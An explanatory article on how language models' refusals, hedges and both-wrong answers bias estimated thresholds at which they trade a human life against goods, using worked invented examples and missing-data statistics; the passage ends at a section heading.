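# How refusals and other non-answers affect estimates of what language models trade against human lives

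## How a threshold is estimated, and what a refusal leaves unknown

In some experiments on the values of large language models, researchers ask a model to choose between a human life and some quantity of another good. They raise the quantity step by step to find the threshold, or indifference point, at which the model is equally likely to pick either. A statistical model fitted to the choices estimates this threshold, which is the number of units of the good equal in value to one life. Language models often decline to choose, and how the analyst counts those replies can change the estimate substantially.

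In this invented example, a researcher asks a model seven times whether it would save one human life or save N paintings from destruction, with a larger N each time. The model gives these replies.

| N | Reply | Recorded as |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | "The life." | life |
| 100 | "The life." | life |
| 500 | "I can't help with choosing between a person and works of art." | refusal |
| 1,000 | "A life is irreplaceable, but so is much of this heritage. It depends on what you value." | hedge |
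| 2,000 | "Neither. Both losses would be unacceptable." | both-wrong answer |
| 10,000 | "The paintings." | paintings |
| 100,000 | "The paintings." | paintings |

The four choices put the switch somewhere between 100 and 10,000 paintings. The other three replies are non-answers, meaning replies that pick neither option. A refusal is either a reply that declines to choose or a block by the provider's safety filter. A hedge discusses both options without committing to either, and a both-wrong answer rejects both as unacceptable.

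*Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), lists five ways a model can word an abstention: it says it cannot assist, disputes the question, gives several perspectives without a preference, answers cautiously with a disclaimer, or cites a lack of knowledge. The survey also describes partial abstention, where a model declines and then guesses anyway. "I can't choose, but I suppose the life" is both a refusal and a choice, so two analysts could easily record it differently. The survey leaves out replies that ignore or reframe the question, which it classes as failures to follow instructions. When estimating a threshold, these replies are non-answers too, because a model that proposes carrying the person and the paintings out together has still not chosen between them.

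### The threshold model

The amounts range over several powers of ten, so the analyst works with x = log10(N), which is 2 for 100 paintings and 3 for 1,000. Under forced choice, a question format that permits only one of the two options as an answer, the model of the data is

P(paintings) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(x − t)))

Here t is the threshold on the log scale, and the slope b sets how sharply the probability changes around t. When x equals t, the exponent is zero, so the probability is one half for any slope.

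The examples from here on use an invented model with t = 3, which is a threshold of 1,000 paintings, and b = 2. At N = 100, x − t is −1, so the probability of choosing the paintings is 1/(1 + e²), or 0.12. The probability rises to 0.50 at N = 1,000 and to 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, at N = 10,000. Each tenfold increase in N multiplies the odds in favour of the paintings by e², about 7.4. With b = 10, the probability at N = 100 would be about 0.00005, and the curve would be close to a step.

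To estimate t and b, the researcher asks the question many times at each N and counts the answers. If k of n choices at some N are for the paintings, that N adds k ln P + (n − k) ln(1 − P) to the log-likelihood, and the fitting program finds the t and b that maximize the total. A hundred forced answers at each of the three amounts would give roughly 12, 50 and 88 choices of the paintings, and the fitted values would be near t = 3 and b = 2. The formula has no term for a non-answer, which counts toward neither k nor n − k, so the researcher has to decide how to treat non-answers before fitting.

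It also matters which questions go unanswered. The information that one answer adds about t (the Fisher information, in statistics) is b²P(1 − P). This is 1.00 at N = 1,000, 0.42 at N = 100 or 10,000, and only 0.07 at N = 10. If a model hedges mostly on close calls, as the one in the table does, the analyst loses the most informative answers.

Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, used almost the same design, but with money against discomfort instead of paintings against lives. They told six language models to act as a user's assistant and to answer only "Yes" or "No" to offers such as a refund for waiting an extra hour. They varied the sum from €0.10 to €1,000 in 100 steps on a log scale, repeated the experiments five times, and fitted a logistic curve to find the price at which the probability of acceptance was one half. For GPT-4o, the price of a 60-minute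 wait was €5.32. Rewording the question in the first person lowered it to €2.49, so the threshold depends on the prompt as well as the model.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) estimates exchange rates in more steps. It collects forced choices between many pairs of outcomes and models each outcome's utility as normally distributed across repeated askings. It then fits a curve of the form a ln(N) + c to the average utilities of N units of a good. If a life has average utility u, N paintings match it when ln(N) = (u − c)/a. The model is then equally likely to choose either, so this N is the threshold as defined here. The logistic formula above follows from the same utility curve if the random part of the choice is logistic and its spread stays constant.

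Both methods assume that offering more of the good never makes the model less likely to choose it. This mostly seems to hold. Cedro and colleagues report sharp, monotonic boundaries in most cases, but some of their models suddenly turned down offers of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000. The paintings example uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, but a real study should not ask only about powers of ten.

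### Why an answer is missing

Whether the analyst can safely ignore the non-answers depends on what produced them. Rubin (1976) worked out the general conditions in *Inference and Missing Data*, and statisticians now sort missing data into three classes based on his work. The explainer *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates them with a weighing scale, and each case has a counterpart in the paintings experiment.

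Data are missing completely at random if every case has the same chance of being missing, as when the scale's batteries run out. In the experiment, this would happen if a server dropped one request in twenty, regardless of N and what the model would have chosen.

Data are, confusingly, called missing at random when the chance of a gap may depend on things the analyst has recorded but, given those, does not depend on the missing value. An example is a scale that fails more often on a soft surface, whatever the weight, when the analyst knows the surface. A safety filter that reads only the prompt also meets this condition, because it acts before the model makes a choice. It may block more prompts when N is large or when they contain the word "die". The analyst has to keep the wording in the analysis, because the condition fails if the wording affects both the blocks and the choices and the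 analyst pools all the wordings.

Data are missing not at random if the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, as when a scale fails more often under heavy objects. A filter that checks the finished reply and more often blocks replies that favor sacrificing a person would produce such gaps. So would a model that declines mainly when it would otherwise have picked the paintings.

Let Y be the choice the model would make if forced and R the event of a non-answer, with the wording held fixed. The probability of R given Y and N is constant in the battery case, depends on N alone in the soft-surface case, and depends on Y as well in the heavy-object case. Nobody observes Y when R occurs. Suppose 100 askings at N = 1,000 give 30 choices of the life, 30 of the paintings and 40 refusals. If the refusals are missing at random, the forced-choice probability of choosing the paintings is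 about 0.50. It is 0.30 if the model would have chosen the life in all 40 refusals, and 0.70 if it would have chosen the paintings in all 40. The counts are the same under all three assumptions, so no test of the counts can show which estimate is right.

Before an analyst can ignore missing answers in likelihood inference, Rubin also requires that the parameters of the process that causes them be distinct from the parameters of interest. A model that hedges on close calls could break this condition. If its hedging depends only on how far N lies from the threshold t, the answers are missing at random given N, but the values of N at which it hedges carry information about t. Leaving out the hedges would not bias the estimate in that case, but it would discard that information.

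In *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out that Rubin (1976) did not use the term "missing completely at random" and wrote instead of data "observed at random". They also find two meanings of "missing at random" in the literature. Rubin's definition covers only the pattern of missing data that actually occurred, while most later writers mean every pattern that could have occurred. A run in which the model answered every prompt automatically meets Rubin's definition, even if the filter would have blocked some choices of the paintings in another run. A standard error describes how an estimate would vary over repeated runs, so an analyst who reports one should have the later, stricter definition in mind.

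### When a refusal is a censored observation

A refusal often doesn't justify concluding that N was too low and that the threshold lies above it. Drawing that conclusion would treat the refusal as a censored observation, meaning one whose value is known only to lie above a limit, below a limit or within an interval.

*Ignorability and Coarse Data* (Heitjan and Rubin, 1991) treats rounded, censored and missing data as cases where the analyst knows only a set of values that contains the exact one. If a model picks the life at every amount up to 100,000 paintings, its threshold is at least 100,000. If its only response is a bare refusal at N = 1,000, the threshold could still be any positive number. A refusal therefore counts as censored data only if it shows whether the threshold is above or below N.

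Some refusals show which side of N the threshold is on. "No number of paintings could justify a death, so I won't make this trade" puts it above N, and taken literally expresses a lexical preference, under which no finite threshold exists. "I can't compare these" doesn't show whether the threshold is above or below N. A run of refusals may also add no information. If a model picks the life up to N = 100 and refuses at every larger amount, the threshold is probably above 100, but the evidence for that comes from the choices, not the refusals. Under forced choice, the same model might have switched at 150, or never.

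The results of Cedro and colleagues include real examples of censored thresholds. Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model, turned down every sum up to €1,000 for an electric shock at half the user's pain tolerance, and accepted every sum down to €0.10 for an hour's wait for food. The paper lists these prices as above €1,000 and below €0.10. It describes Mixtral as refusing the shock, but the model answered "No", which is a choice rather than a non-answer, and the limits come from a long series of such choices. The paper's average price for Mixtral, €252.72, is what one gets by treating €1,000 and €0.10 as exact prices. It is close to the lowest value the average could have, since the price of the shock might be any amount above €1,000 or might not exist.

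If a model never switches, its threshold may be censored, meaning that it lies beyond the largest N tested. The model may also have no threshold, or it may be giving the same reply regardless of N. Swapping the order of the options exposes one version of the last case, a model that always picks whichever option comes first.

Truncated data are a different problem, because whole cases are missing and nobody has counted them. This happens when a script repeats each request until it receives an "A" or a "B" and saves only that answer. The resulting file looks like a complete forced-choice experiment, but an analyst cannot tell from it how often the model declined, and so cannot use any method that requires the number of non-answers.

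A model that gives no answer may also have no hidden choice to estimate. A voter who says "don't know" before a referendum may still vote later, which would supply an answer. *Taking "Don't Knows" as Valid Responses* (Kroh, 2006) discusses a different case, in which a survey question does not apply to the respondent. That respondent has no true score, and filling one in describes a situation that never arose. If a model has no ranking of lives against paintings, its non-answer is a third outcome with the same standing as the other two, and the analyst should give it its own probability.

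### Three quantities an analyst may want

How much this matters depends on what the threshold is used for. An analyst may want to know what the model would choose if forced to, what it does when it can refuse, or what would happen if it refused in actual use.

Mazeika and colleagues use a forced choice. Their prompt tells the model to respond with only "A" or "B", and they present each pair in both orders. This format does not entirely eliminate non-answers. When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders, though it chose the money both times at $10,000 and the car both times at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as an expression of indifference, and they show that averaging over the two orders makes their fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. That is good evidence for scoring such pairs as 50–50 but weaker evidence of indifference, because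 a model that had no ranking of the two options, or that would have declined if allowed, could also pick "A" both times.

Models can behave very differently when they are free to refuse. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them reply "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of naming a value. Between 48.2% and 100% of the replies were neutral, depending on the model. Listing "Depends" as an option probably produces more neutral replies than models would give unprompted, and none of the questions involved trading something against a human life. Still, a forced-choice format would have recorded every neutral reply as a preference.

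In the paintings example, suppose the model is free to refuse and is asked 100 times at each N. At N = 1,000 it chooses the life 20 times and the paintings 20 times, and gives 60 non-answers. At N = 10,000 it chooses the life 4 times and the paintings 30 times, and gives 66 non-answers. The paintings' share of the choices rises from 50% to 88%, as in the forced-choice curve, but their share of all replies rises only from 20% to 30%.

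The outcome in use depends on the default, meaning what the surrounding system does when the model gives no usable answer. If the default saves the person, the person survives in 70 of the 100 cases at N = 10,000. If the default saves the paintings, they survive in 80 of the 100 cases at N = 1,000, so the two outcomes are equally likely at some N below 1,000. An analyst who knows the default can correctly count every non-answer as a choice of the default option when estimating outcomes in use, though the same count would be a guess about what the model would choose if forced. The default is fairly clear in the assistant task of Cedro and colleagues. If nobody accepts the offer, the user presumably goes to the appointment as planned, so a refusal would have the same effect as a "No".

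## What dropping or recoding refusals does to the threshold

The model in the paintings example has a known forced-choice threshold of 1,000 paintings and a slope of 2, so we can calculate exactly how far each treatment of the refusals moves the estimate. In these calculations, "refusal" also covers hedges and both-wrong answers, because the arithmetic is the same for all three.

Dropping refusals is probably the most common way to handle them. Lin and Liu (2026), in *When Listwise Deletion Works*, found that 80 of 158 observational studies from two leading political science journals state or imply that the researchers dropped incomplete cases. Software can also drop refusals without the researcher choosing to. The glm() function in the statistics language R, which fits logistic curves, drops rows with missing values by default, so a refusal stored as a missing value disappears without any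 warning in the results.

### How dropping moves the threshold

Let P be the probability that the model would choose the paintings at some N if forced. Let rG be the share of these would-be paintings answers that the model refuses to give (G for the good), and rL the share of would-be life answers that it refuses to give. Out of all askings, a share P(1 − rG) then ends in a choice of the paintings and a share (1 − P)(1 − rL) in a choice of the life. An analyst who drops the refusals sees only the ratio of the two:

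odds after dropping = [P / (1 − P)] × [(1 − rG) / (1 − rL)]

In the threshold model the log of P/(1 − P) is b(x − t), so

log-odds after dropping = b(x − t) + ln[(1 − rG) / (1 − rL)]

The estimated threshold is the x at which this equals zero:

threshold after dropping = t + (1/b) ln[(1 − rL) / (1 − rG)]

*Prediction-based Inference in Electronic Health Record (EHR)-linked Biobanks with Clinically Informative Outcomes* (2026) gives the same log-odds formula for health records in which some outcomes are missing.

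Suppose the model refuses 60% of the time when it would otherwise have chosen the paintings, and never when it would have chosen the life. If it is asked 100 times at N = 1,000, it chooses the life 50 times and the paintings 20 times, and refuses 30 times. Dropping the refusals leaves the paintings with 29% of the choices, although a forced choice would have given them 50%. Their share reaches 50% at about N = 2,870, where the forced-choice probability is 71%. Dropping refusals therefore raises the estimated threshold from 1,000 to about 2,870.

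If rG and rL are the same at every N, dropping refusals shifts the curve sideways without changing its slope. Epidemiologists rely on this property in case-control studies, where they recruit a much larger share of the sick than of the healthy. Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter (2015), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*, show that if missingness depends only on the outcome, a logistic regression on the complete records still estimates the effect of an exposure without bias in large samples, and only the intercept is wrong. This is enough for epidemiologists, who want the slope, but it is much less useful here because the threshold is minus the intercept divided by the slope, so an error in the intercept also makes the threshold wrong.

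Selective refusal also shifts the threshold more when the model's choices change gradually with N. With a steep slope (b = 10), the same 60% refusal rate moves the threshold from 1,000 to only about 1,230, but with a shallow slope (b = 1) the threshold rises to about 8,250.

### When dropping does no harm

If rG equals rL at every N, the logarithm is zero and the threshold doesn't move, even if the refusal rate is high or varies with N. For example, a filter that reads only the prompt and blocks 10% of requests at N = 100 and 90% at N = 1,000 doesn't change the proportions among the remaining choices. The researcher does need ten times as many requests at N = 1,000 to get the same precision as without the filter. Bartlett and colleagues treat this case as missingness that depends only on the covariates, which biases neither the slope nor the intercept.

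They also describe a mixed case, in which the chance of a complete record is one factor that depends on the exposure multiplied by another that depends on the outcome. In the paintings experiment, this would happen if a prompt filter blocked more requests at large N and the model separately refused 60% of the times it would have chosen the paintings. The filter's factor cancels, so dropping the non-answers gives a threshold of 2,870, as before.

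All of this assumes that the true curve is logistic. If it isn't, no logistic curve can match it at every value of N, and the fitted curve depends on how many answers there are at each value. Refusals that remove answers at some values of N therefore change the fit. Bartlett and colleagues expect the extra bias to be small when the model is only mildly wrong.

Counts of choices and refusals can't show whether refusals depend on N alone, even at several values of N. Suppose a model has a threshold of 1,000 and refuses 60% of the time when it would otherwise choose the paintings. It refuses about 7% of the time at N = 100, 30% at N = 1,000 and 53% at N = 10,000. Now suppose a second model has a threshold of 2,870 and refuses at those same rates, but its refusals depend only on N. The expected counts would be the same for both models. Dropping refusals would therefore give a threshold of about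 2,870 for both, which is correct for the second model but almost three times too high for the first.

### Case A: refusals replace only answers for the paintings

A model that never minds saying "the life" but sometimes declines to say "the paintings" seems a fairly natural result of training against endorsing a death. In this case rL is zero. Coding every refusal as the paintings restores the true curve and gives 1,000. Coding every refusal as the life makes the paintings' share P(1 − rG), which reaches one half at

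t + (1/b) ln[1 / (1 − 2rG)]

| Share of would-be paintings answers refused | Dropping | Coding as the life | Coding as the paintings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1,290 | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| 0.40 | 1,800 | 6,380 | 1,000 |
| 0.45 | 1,990 | 14,200 | 1,000 |
| 0.60 | 2,870 | no crossing | 1,000 |

Dropping refusals makes the estimated threshold gradually less accurate as refusals become more common, while coding them as choices of the life makes it grow without bound as rG approaches one half. With that coding, at rG = 0.6, the paintings' share levels off at 40% however large N becomes. An analyst might conclude from that curve that the model has a lexical preference for life, though under forced choice it switches to the paintings when there are 1,000 of them.

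The formula for coding refusals as the life doesn't contain rL, because that coding is correct for every refusal that would have been a life answer. It is wrong only for refusals that would have been paintings answers, and coding refusals as the paintings makes the opposite mistakes. Both codings therefore give the wrong threshold even when refusals are unrelated to the choice. If a faulty server loses 20% of all replies at random, dropping the lost replies still gives a threshold of 1,000, but coding them as the life gives 1,800 and coding them as the paintings gives about 560.

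Asking more often doesn't remove the bias from dropping or recoding refusals. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) describes a Facebook survey with about 250,000 responses a week that overestimated first-dose vaccination among American adults by 17 percentage points in May 2021. In April its estimate was about as accurate as one from a simple random sample of fewer than ten people. The paper's formula for the error multiplies the correlation between responding and the answer, a term for how much of the population is missing, and the spread of the answers. If the correlation isn't zero, a large sample mostly shrinks the reported margin of error rather than the actual error.

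The same thing happens in the paintings experiment at rG = 0.2. Asking the question 100 times at each of N = 100, 1,000 and 10,000 gives a 95% interval, after dropping refusals, of roughly 910 to 1,840, which includes the true threshold. Asking it 10,000 times at each amount narrows the interval to about 1,250 to 1,340, and the true threshold is well outside it.

### Case B: refusals on close calls

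Suppose instead that the model refuses when the options seem nearly equal. Each time the question is asked, let the advantage of the paintings be u = b(x − t) plus random noise with a logistic distribution. Under forced choice, the model picks the paintings if u is positive and the life if u is negative, which is exactly the threshold model. If it can refuse, it picks the paintings only if u is above 1, picks the life only if u is below −1, and refuses in between. Because the same noise affects both the refusal and the forced choice, whether an answer is missing depends on what it would have been, even at a fixed N.

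A hundred askings at each amount give about these results:

| N | Life | Paintings | Refusal | Paintings' share of choices | Forced-choice share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73 | 5 | 22 | 6% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 27 | 27 | 46 | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 73 | 22 | 94% | 88% |

Dropping refusals still gives a threshold of 1,000, even though the model refuses 46% of the time there, because rG and rL are equal at that point by symmetry. They differ elsewhere. At N = 10,000, the model refuses 60% of its would-be life answers, most of which would have been narrow decisions, but only 17% of its would-be paintings answers. Dropping therefore removes much of the less common answer on each side of the threshold. This raises the slope at the threshold from 2 to 2.92, a factor of about 1.46, and makes the model look more decisive than it is.

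Cornish, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome*, studied a related problem in medicine, where missingness depends on a continuous measurement that the analyst has split into two categories. They found that the slopes were biased, but generally only slightly. The bias is larger here because the dependence is unusually strong: the model always refuses inside the band and never outside it.

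If the analyst codes refusals as choices of the life, the paintings count as chosen only when u is above 1. This raises the threshold by 1/b, or half a unit on the log scale, to about 3,160. Coding refusals as choices of the paintings lowers it to about 316. Both codings keep the slope at exactly 2, so both curves look good even though their thresholds differ by a factor of ten. Morgan and colleagues (2012), whose work García-Pérez presents in a lecture on fitting such curves, found a similar shift in people. They told observers to respond "left" when uncertain, and the observers' curves moved sideways with no loss of sensitivity.

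*The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) describes a similar band in experiments on perception. An observer compares two stimuli, such as two patterns of different contrast, and is undecided when the perceived difference falls between two boundaries. The boundaries need not be equally far from zero. This matters a lot for lives and paintings, because dropping refusals puts the threshold at the midpoint of the band, whether or not the model is indifferent there. Coding refusals as choices of the life puts the threshold at the upper edge, and coding them as choices of the paintings puts it at the lower edge. Dropping them gave the right answer in case B only because the band was centred on indifference.

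A model reluctant to sacrifice a person might have a lopsided refusal band. Suppose it picks the life when u is negative, refuses when u is between 0 and 2, and picks the paintings when u is above 2. Dropping the refusals then gives a threshold of 3,160, coding them as choices of the life gives 10,000, and coding them as choices of the paintings gives the correct value, 1,000. In perception experiments, this kind of bias usually favours the stimulus shown first or second, so comparing the two orders exposes it, but swapping options "A" and "B" would not expose a reluctance attached to the life itself.

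Forcing the model to answer may not recover the threshold of 1,000 either. The calculation assumed that a forced model follows the sign of u, however small u is. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana instead assume that undecided observers guess, possibly with a bias toward one response. They show that forced-choice data fit almost equally well whether one assumes no indecision or indecision with biased guessing. A forced-choice threshold may therefore partly reflect how the model guesses. If the model in case B resolved 75% of its undecided cases in favour of the life, its forced-choice threshold would be about 1,900. If it resolved all of them that way, the threshold would be 3,160, the same as if every refusal were coded as choosing the life.

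### Splitting refusals half and half

Gustav Fechner, the nineteenth-century founder of psychophysics, suggested counting each undecided answer as half a vote for each side. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana report doing this in one of their earlier studies. Splitting the answers this way always puts the crossing in the same place as dropping them, even though it looks like a compromise between the two codings.

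To see why, let g, l and u now be the shares of all responses that choose the paintings, choose the life and refuse, so that g + l + u = 1. Splitting the refusals gives the paintings a share of g + u/2, and dropping them gives g/(g + l). Both equal one half exactly when g = l, whatever causes the refusals. The two methods must therefore give the same threshold, so an analyst who reports that it "was the same whether we dropped or split the refusals" has not tested its robustness.

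Dropping and splitting do give different slopes. Splitting adds refusals equally to both sides, which pulls every share toward one half and flattens the curve. In case B, the slope at the threshold is 2.92 after dropping and about 1.57 after splitting, while the true value is 2. Mazeika and colleagues also use a half-and-half split when they count a model that answers "A" in both orders as 50–50, so the raw crossing stays where it would have been if they had dropped those pairs.

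Replacing refusals with the most common answer has the same limitation. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) asked twenty language models to choose between two legitimate courses of action in 225 scenarios about cultural values, repeating each question 30 or 50 times. It dropped refusals and unreadable replies, and as a check reran the analysis with each scenario's most common answer in their place. That check is reasonable for ranking models by how often they pick one pole, which is the paper's purpose. It would be no use for a threshold, because adding votes to the majority at each N never changes which option has the majority.

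Their missing data were also very uneven. Only 1.79% of the English replies were unusable, but in 38 combinations of a model and a scenario, none of the 30 runs gave a usable answer. These combinations account for 1,140 of the 2,658 unusable replies. If 2% of the replies near the threshold were missing in the paintings experiment, dropping them would cause an error of about 5% at worst. But a threshold study with a similar overall rate could lose every answer at the one amount needed to locate the threshold.

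### What the fitted curve reports

Each threshold so far is the N at which the paintings' expected share equals one half. Researchers usually fit a two-parameter logistic curve and report its threshold instead, which can be quite different if the recoded data no longer follow that shape.

When the refusals in case A at rG = 0.2 are coded as choices of the life, the paintings' share levels off at 80%. A two-parameter logistic has to approach 100%, so fitting it to the plateau flattens the slope and moves the threshold. With equal numbers of askings at N = 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the fitted threshold is about 2,330. Adding N = 10 and N = 100,000 raises it to about 3,520. The actual crossing is 1,800 in both experiments.

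At rG = 0.6 there is no crossing, but the program still reports a threshold of about 31,700 on the three-amount grid and about 146,000 on the five-amount grid. Both values lie beyond the largest N tested, which ought to make an analyst suspicious. The missing crossing would be visible in a plot of the raw shares, but not in a table that lists only thresholds.

In case A, dropping refusals is safer in this respect, because the remaining choices still follow a logistic curve and the fitted threshold is 1,290 or 2,870 on every grid. In case B, the data follow a logistic curve exactly under either recoding but not when refusals are dropped, though the threshold fitted after dropping them is still 1,000 if the grid is centred on 1,000.

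Perception researchers have the same trouble with lapses, which are wrong answers that have nothing to do with the stimulus and keep the curve from reaching 100%. *Fitting the psychometric function* describes the common practice of fixing the lapse rate at zero or a small constant and cautions that a wrong value may add an unknown bias to the threshold. Prins instead estimated the lapse rate along with the other parameters in simulations and still found systematic biases in thresholds and slopes, especially when an adaptive method chose the stimuli. Searching for a model's threshold by raising N after each choice of the life and lowering it after each choice of the paintings is also adaptive, so it may have the same problem.

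Adding a ceiling parameter wouldn't show what the refusals mean, either. In case A at rG = 0.6, a fit with a free ceiling would estimate the ceiling at 40% and put the midpoint of the rise at the true threshold of 1,000, because the ceiling matches how this model refuses. The fit would estimate the threshold less accurately for the lopsided band, where refusals become rare at large N and the curve still reaches 100%.

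In one survey, the choice of curve determined whether dropping protest answers raised or lowered the mean. Halstead, Luloff and Stevens (1992), in *Protest Bidders in Contingent Valuation*, asked people in New England whether they would give a stated sum each year for wildlife, and analysed the results with protests counted as zero and with protests dropped. In a logistic model on the log of the sum, dropping them raised the median from $7.00 to $9.00 but lowered the mean from $20.43 to $15.77. In a model on the sum itself, dropping them raised the mean from $7.93 to $11.66. The median corresponds to the threshold, because it is the sum at which the fitted probability of a "yes" is one half. The mean also depends on the far end of the curve, which the data constrain less, and this is a good reason to report thresholds rather than average valuations.

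### When a refusal has the effect of a choice

Coding refusals as choices to save the life is usually a mistake when the target is the forced-choice threshold, as it has been so far. But there is a good argument for it when the analyst wants to estimate outcomes in use and the default saves the person, because the person then survives whether the model refuses or chooses the life.

The argument applies equally to the life and the paintings. Several ways of handling a refusal each match one of the simple treatments. This table gives the thresholds for case A when the model refuses 60% of the questions on which it would otherwise have chosen the paintings.

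| What the system does after a refusal | Matching treatment | N at which both outcomes are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Saves the person | Coding as the life | None |
| Saves the paintings | Coding as the paintings | 1,000 |
| Asks again until it gets a choice | Dropping | 2,870 |
| Tosses a coin | Splitting half and half | 2,870 |

"None" is now a correct finding, because in the first of these systems the paintings survive at most 40% of the time at any N. Dropping also now has a practical meaning, because it predicts what happens if the system repeats the question until it gets an answer, provided each attempt is independent of the last. That condition can fail badly. Didenko and colleagues got no usable answer in 30 runs for 38 combinations, and a system that kept asking in those cases might never stop.

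Some systems fit none of the rows. If a refusal means that nobody acts and the fire destroys the paintings and kills the person, either coding would misstate the outcome. If a human operator takes over, the analyst needs to know how often the operator would pick the paintings at each N.

Economists have had a similar argument about people who refuse to put a price on wildlife. Halstead and colleagues cite McGuirk, Stephenson and Taylor, who held that protest answers are legitimate because respondents are valuing a proposed policy and not just a commodity. Someone who likes eagles but hates the proposed fund would vote against it, so a forecast of the vote should count that person as a "no". Halstead and colleagues reply that this may not hold if the survey is meant to value the eagles. The person's "no" is then partly about the fund, and treating it as a value of zero misstates how much they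 value the eagles.

The same objection applies to language models, because the outcome a system produces can differ from what the model prefers. Suppose a system saves the person by default, and its provider adds a filter that blocks 60% of the answers favouring the paintings. The threshold for outcomes disappears, although the model has not changed. It would be odd to say that the model now values a life above any number of paintings, or that its values would reverse if an engineer changed the default.

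Refusing seems to be a choice that reveals something about a model's preferences if the prompt states what happens when the model does not answer. A model that is told "if you do not answer, the paintings will burn and the person will live" and declines has picked an option with a stated outcome, at least if the refusal came from the model and not from a filter. If the prompt does not state whether refusing saves the person, coding a refusal as a choice to save the life credits the model with a decision it may not have made.

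## Models that keep the refusals in the data

Dropping or recoding refusals leaves only two kinds of answer in the data before fitting. An analyst can instead keep the refusals, which again include hedges and answers that call both options wrong, and give each one its own term in the likelihood. This uses more of the data, but every such model must assume something about how refusals relate to choices, and that assumption often determines the threshold.

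### Thresholds known only within a range

The calculations so far concerned one question asked many times, but a study may instead cover many scenarios, with different people at risk and different paintings, and ask about each amount once per scenario. Suppose that in every scenario the model chooses the life below some threshold and the paintings above it. If it answers "life" at 100, refuses at 1,000 and answers "paintings" at 10,000, the threshold for that scenario lies between 100 and 10,000. Coding the refusal as "life" would narrow the range to between 1,000 and 10,000, and coding it as "paintings" would narrow it to between 100 and 1,000, but the refusal itself doesn't support either coding.

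Statisticians call this interval censoring. Let F(x) be the share of scenarios whose log10 threshold is below x. The scenario above contributes F(4) − F(2) to the likelihood, which is the probability that a log threshold falls between 2 and 4. If the log thresholds follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, the contribution is 0.68, compared with 0.34 under either coding. The fitted mean and standard deviation are the values that maximize the product of these terms over all scenarios. A scenario in which the model picks the life at 100 and refuses every larger amount contributes 1 − F(2), because the refusals set no upper limit on the threshold.

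The method assumes that whether the model refuses does not depend on where in the range its threshold lies. If the model refuses only when it would otherwise have picked the paintings, the threshold in the first scenario is below 1,000. The range still contains the threshold, but the likelihood also gives weight to values between 1,000 and 10,000, so the estimated mean is too high.

With the same normal distribution and a largest N of 10,000, the model never switches in 15.9% of scenarios. Suppose the study finds the exact threshold in the rest.

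| Treatment of scenarios that never switch | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping them | 516 | 631 |
| Recording them as 10,000 | 825 | 1,000 |
| Tobit model | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Dropping the scenarios in which the model never switches removes the highest thresholds, and recording them as 10,000 makes those thresholds too low. The second problem affected the average price for Mixtral in the study by Cedro and colleagues. It doesn't affect the median as long as fewer than half the scenarios never switch, because those scenarios belong in the upper half whatever their exact thresholds are. An analyst can then report a median without assuming how high those thresholds go.

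The Tobit model, which James Tobin introduced in 1958, uses the normal density for each exact threshold and the probability 1 − F(4) for each scenario with no switch. It recovers 1,000 if the tail above 10,000 is normal, which the data can't confirm because they contain no thresholds from that tail.

### Scenarios with no finite threshold

A Tobit model assumes that the language model under study would eventually switch in every scenario, which is false if it has a lexical preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes two versions of such a preference from the philosopher James Griffin. In the stronger version, one good "trumps" another if any amount of it is worth more than any amount of the other. In the weaker version, which Griffin calls discontinuity, a large enough amount of the first good is worth more than any amount of the second, but a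 small amount may not be. A language model with the weaker preference might never trade a life for paintings but still accept a tiny risk to a life to save a museum. A study that varies the risk could therefore find a finite threshold where a study of certain deaths finds none.

A mixture model assumes that a share π of scenarios have no finite threshold. A scenario that switches at x contributes (1 − π)f(x) to the likelihood, where f is the density of the finite thresholds on a log10 scale and F is their cumulative distribution. A scenario that hasn't switched by 10,000 contributes π + (1 − π)(1 − F(4)), because it may have no finite threshold or one above 10,000. Medical statisticians use the same structure, which they call a cure model, when some patients will never relapse.

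Suppose 10% of scenarios are lexical and the rest follow the normal distribution used above. The model never switches in 24.3% of scenarios. A Tobit model can fit the extra scenarios without a switch only by shifting and stretching the distribution, which gives a mean threshold of about 1,520 with a standard deviation of 1.11. With the right shape for F, the mixture model recovers the mean of 1,000 for the scenarios that have a threshold. All the scenarios together have no mean, but their median is about 1,380 if the lexical ones count as higher than any number.

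Up to N = 10,000, the analyst can tell a lexical share from a long tail only by trusting the assumed shape of F. Asking about larger amounts helps a lot. At N = 100,000, the mixture predicts no switch in 12% of scenarios, and the fitted Tobit predicts 5%. At one million, they predict 10% and 0.6%. A share that stays flat as N grows is good evidence against an ordinary tail, though thresholds at a billion paintings would also produce a flat share over this range.

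A language model's preferences may also vary when it is asked about the same scenario repeatedly. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports repeated comparisons by seven open-weight models, including Moral Machine dilemmas, in which a runaway car must hit one of two groups. No single utility scale, even with noise, could explain the inconsistencies in their choices. A mixture of several orderings predicted new choices better than a Bradley–Terry model, a logistic model that gives each option one score.

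None of this shows that any of the orderings is lexical. But if a model followed a lexical ordering 20% of the time and the usual curve otherwise, its forced-choice share for the paintings would level off at 80%. Case A produced the same curve when the model refused 20% of would-be paintings answers and the analyst coded the refusals as the life. An analyst could tell the two models apart from the raw replies, where the first answers "the life" and the second refuses, but not from the recoded file.

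### Linking the refusal to the choice

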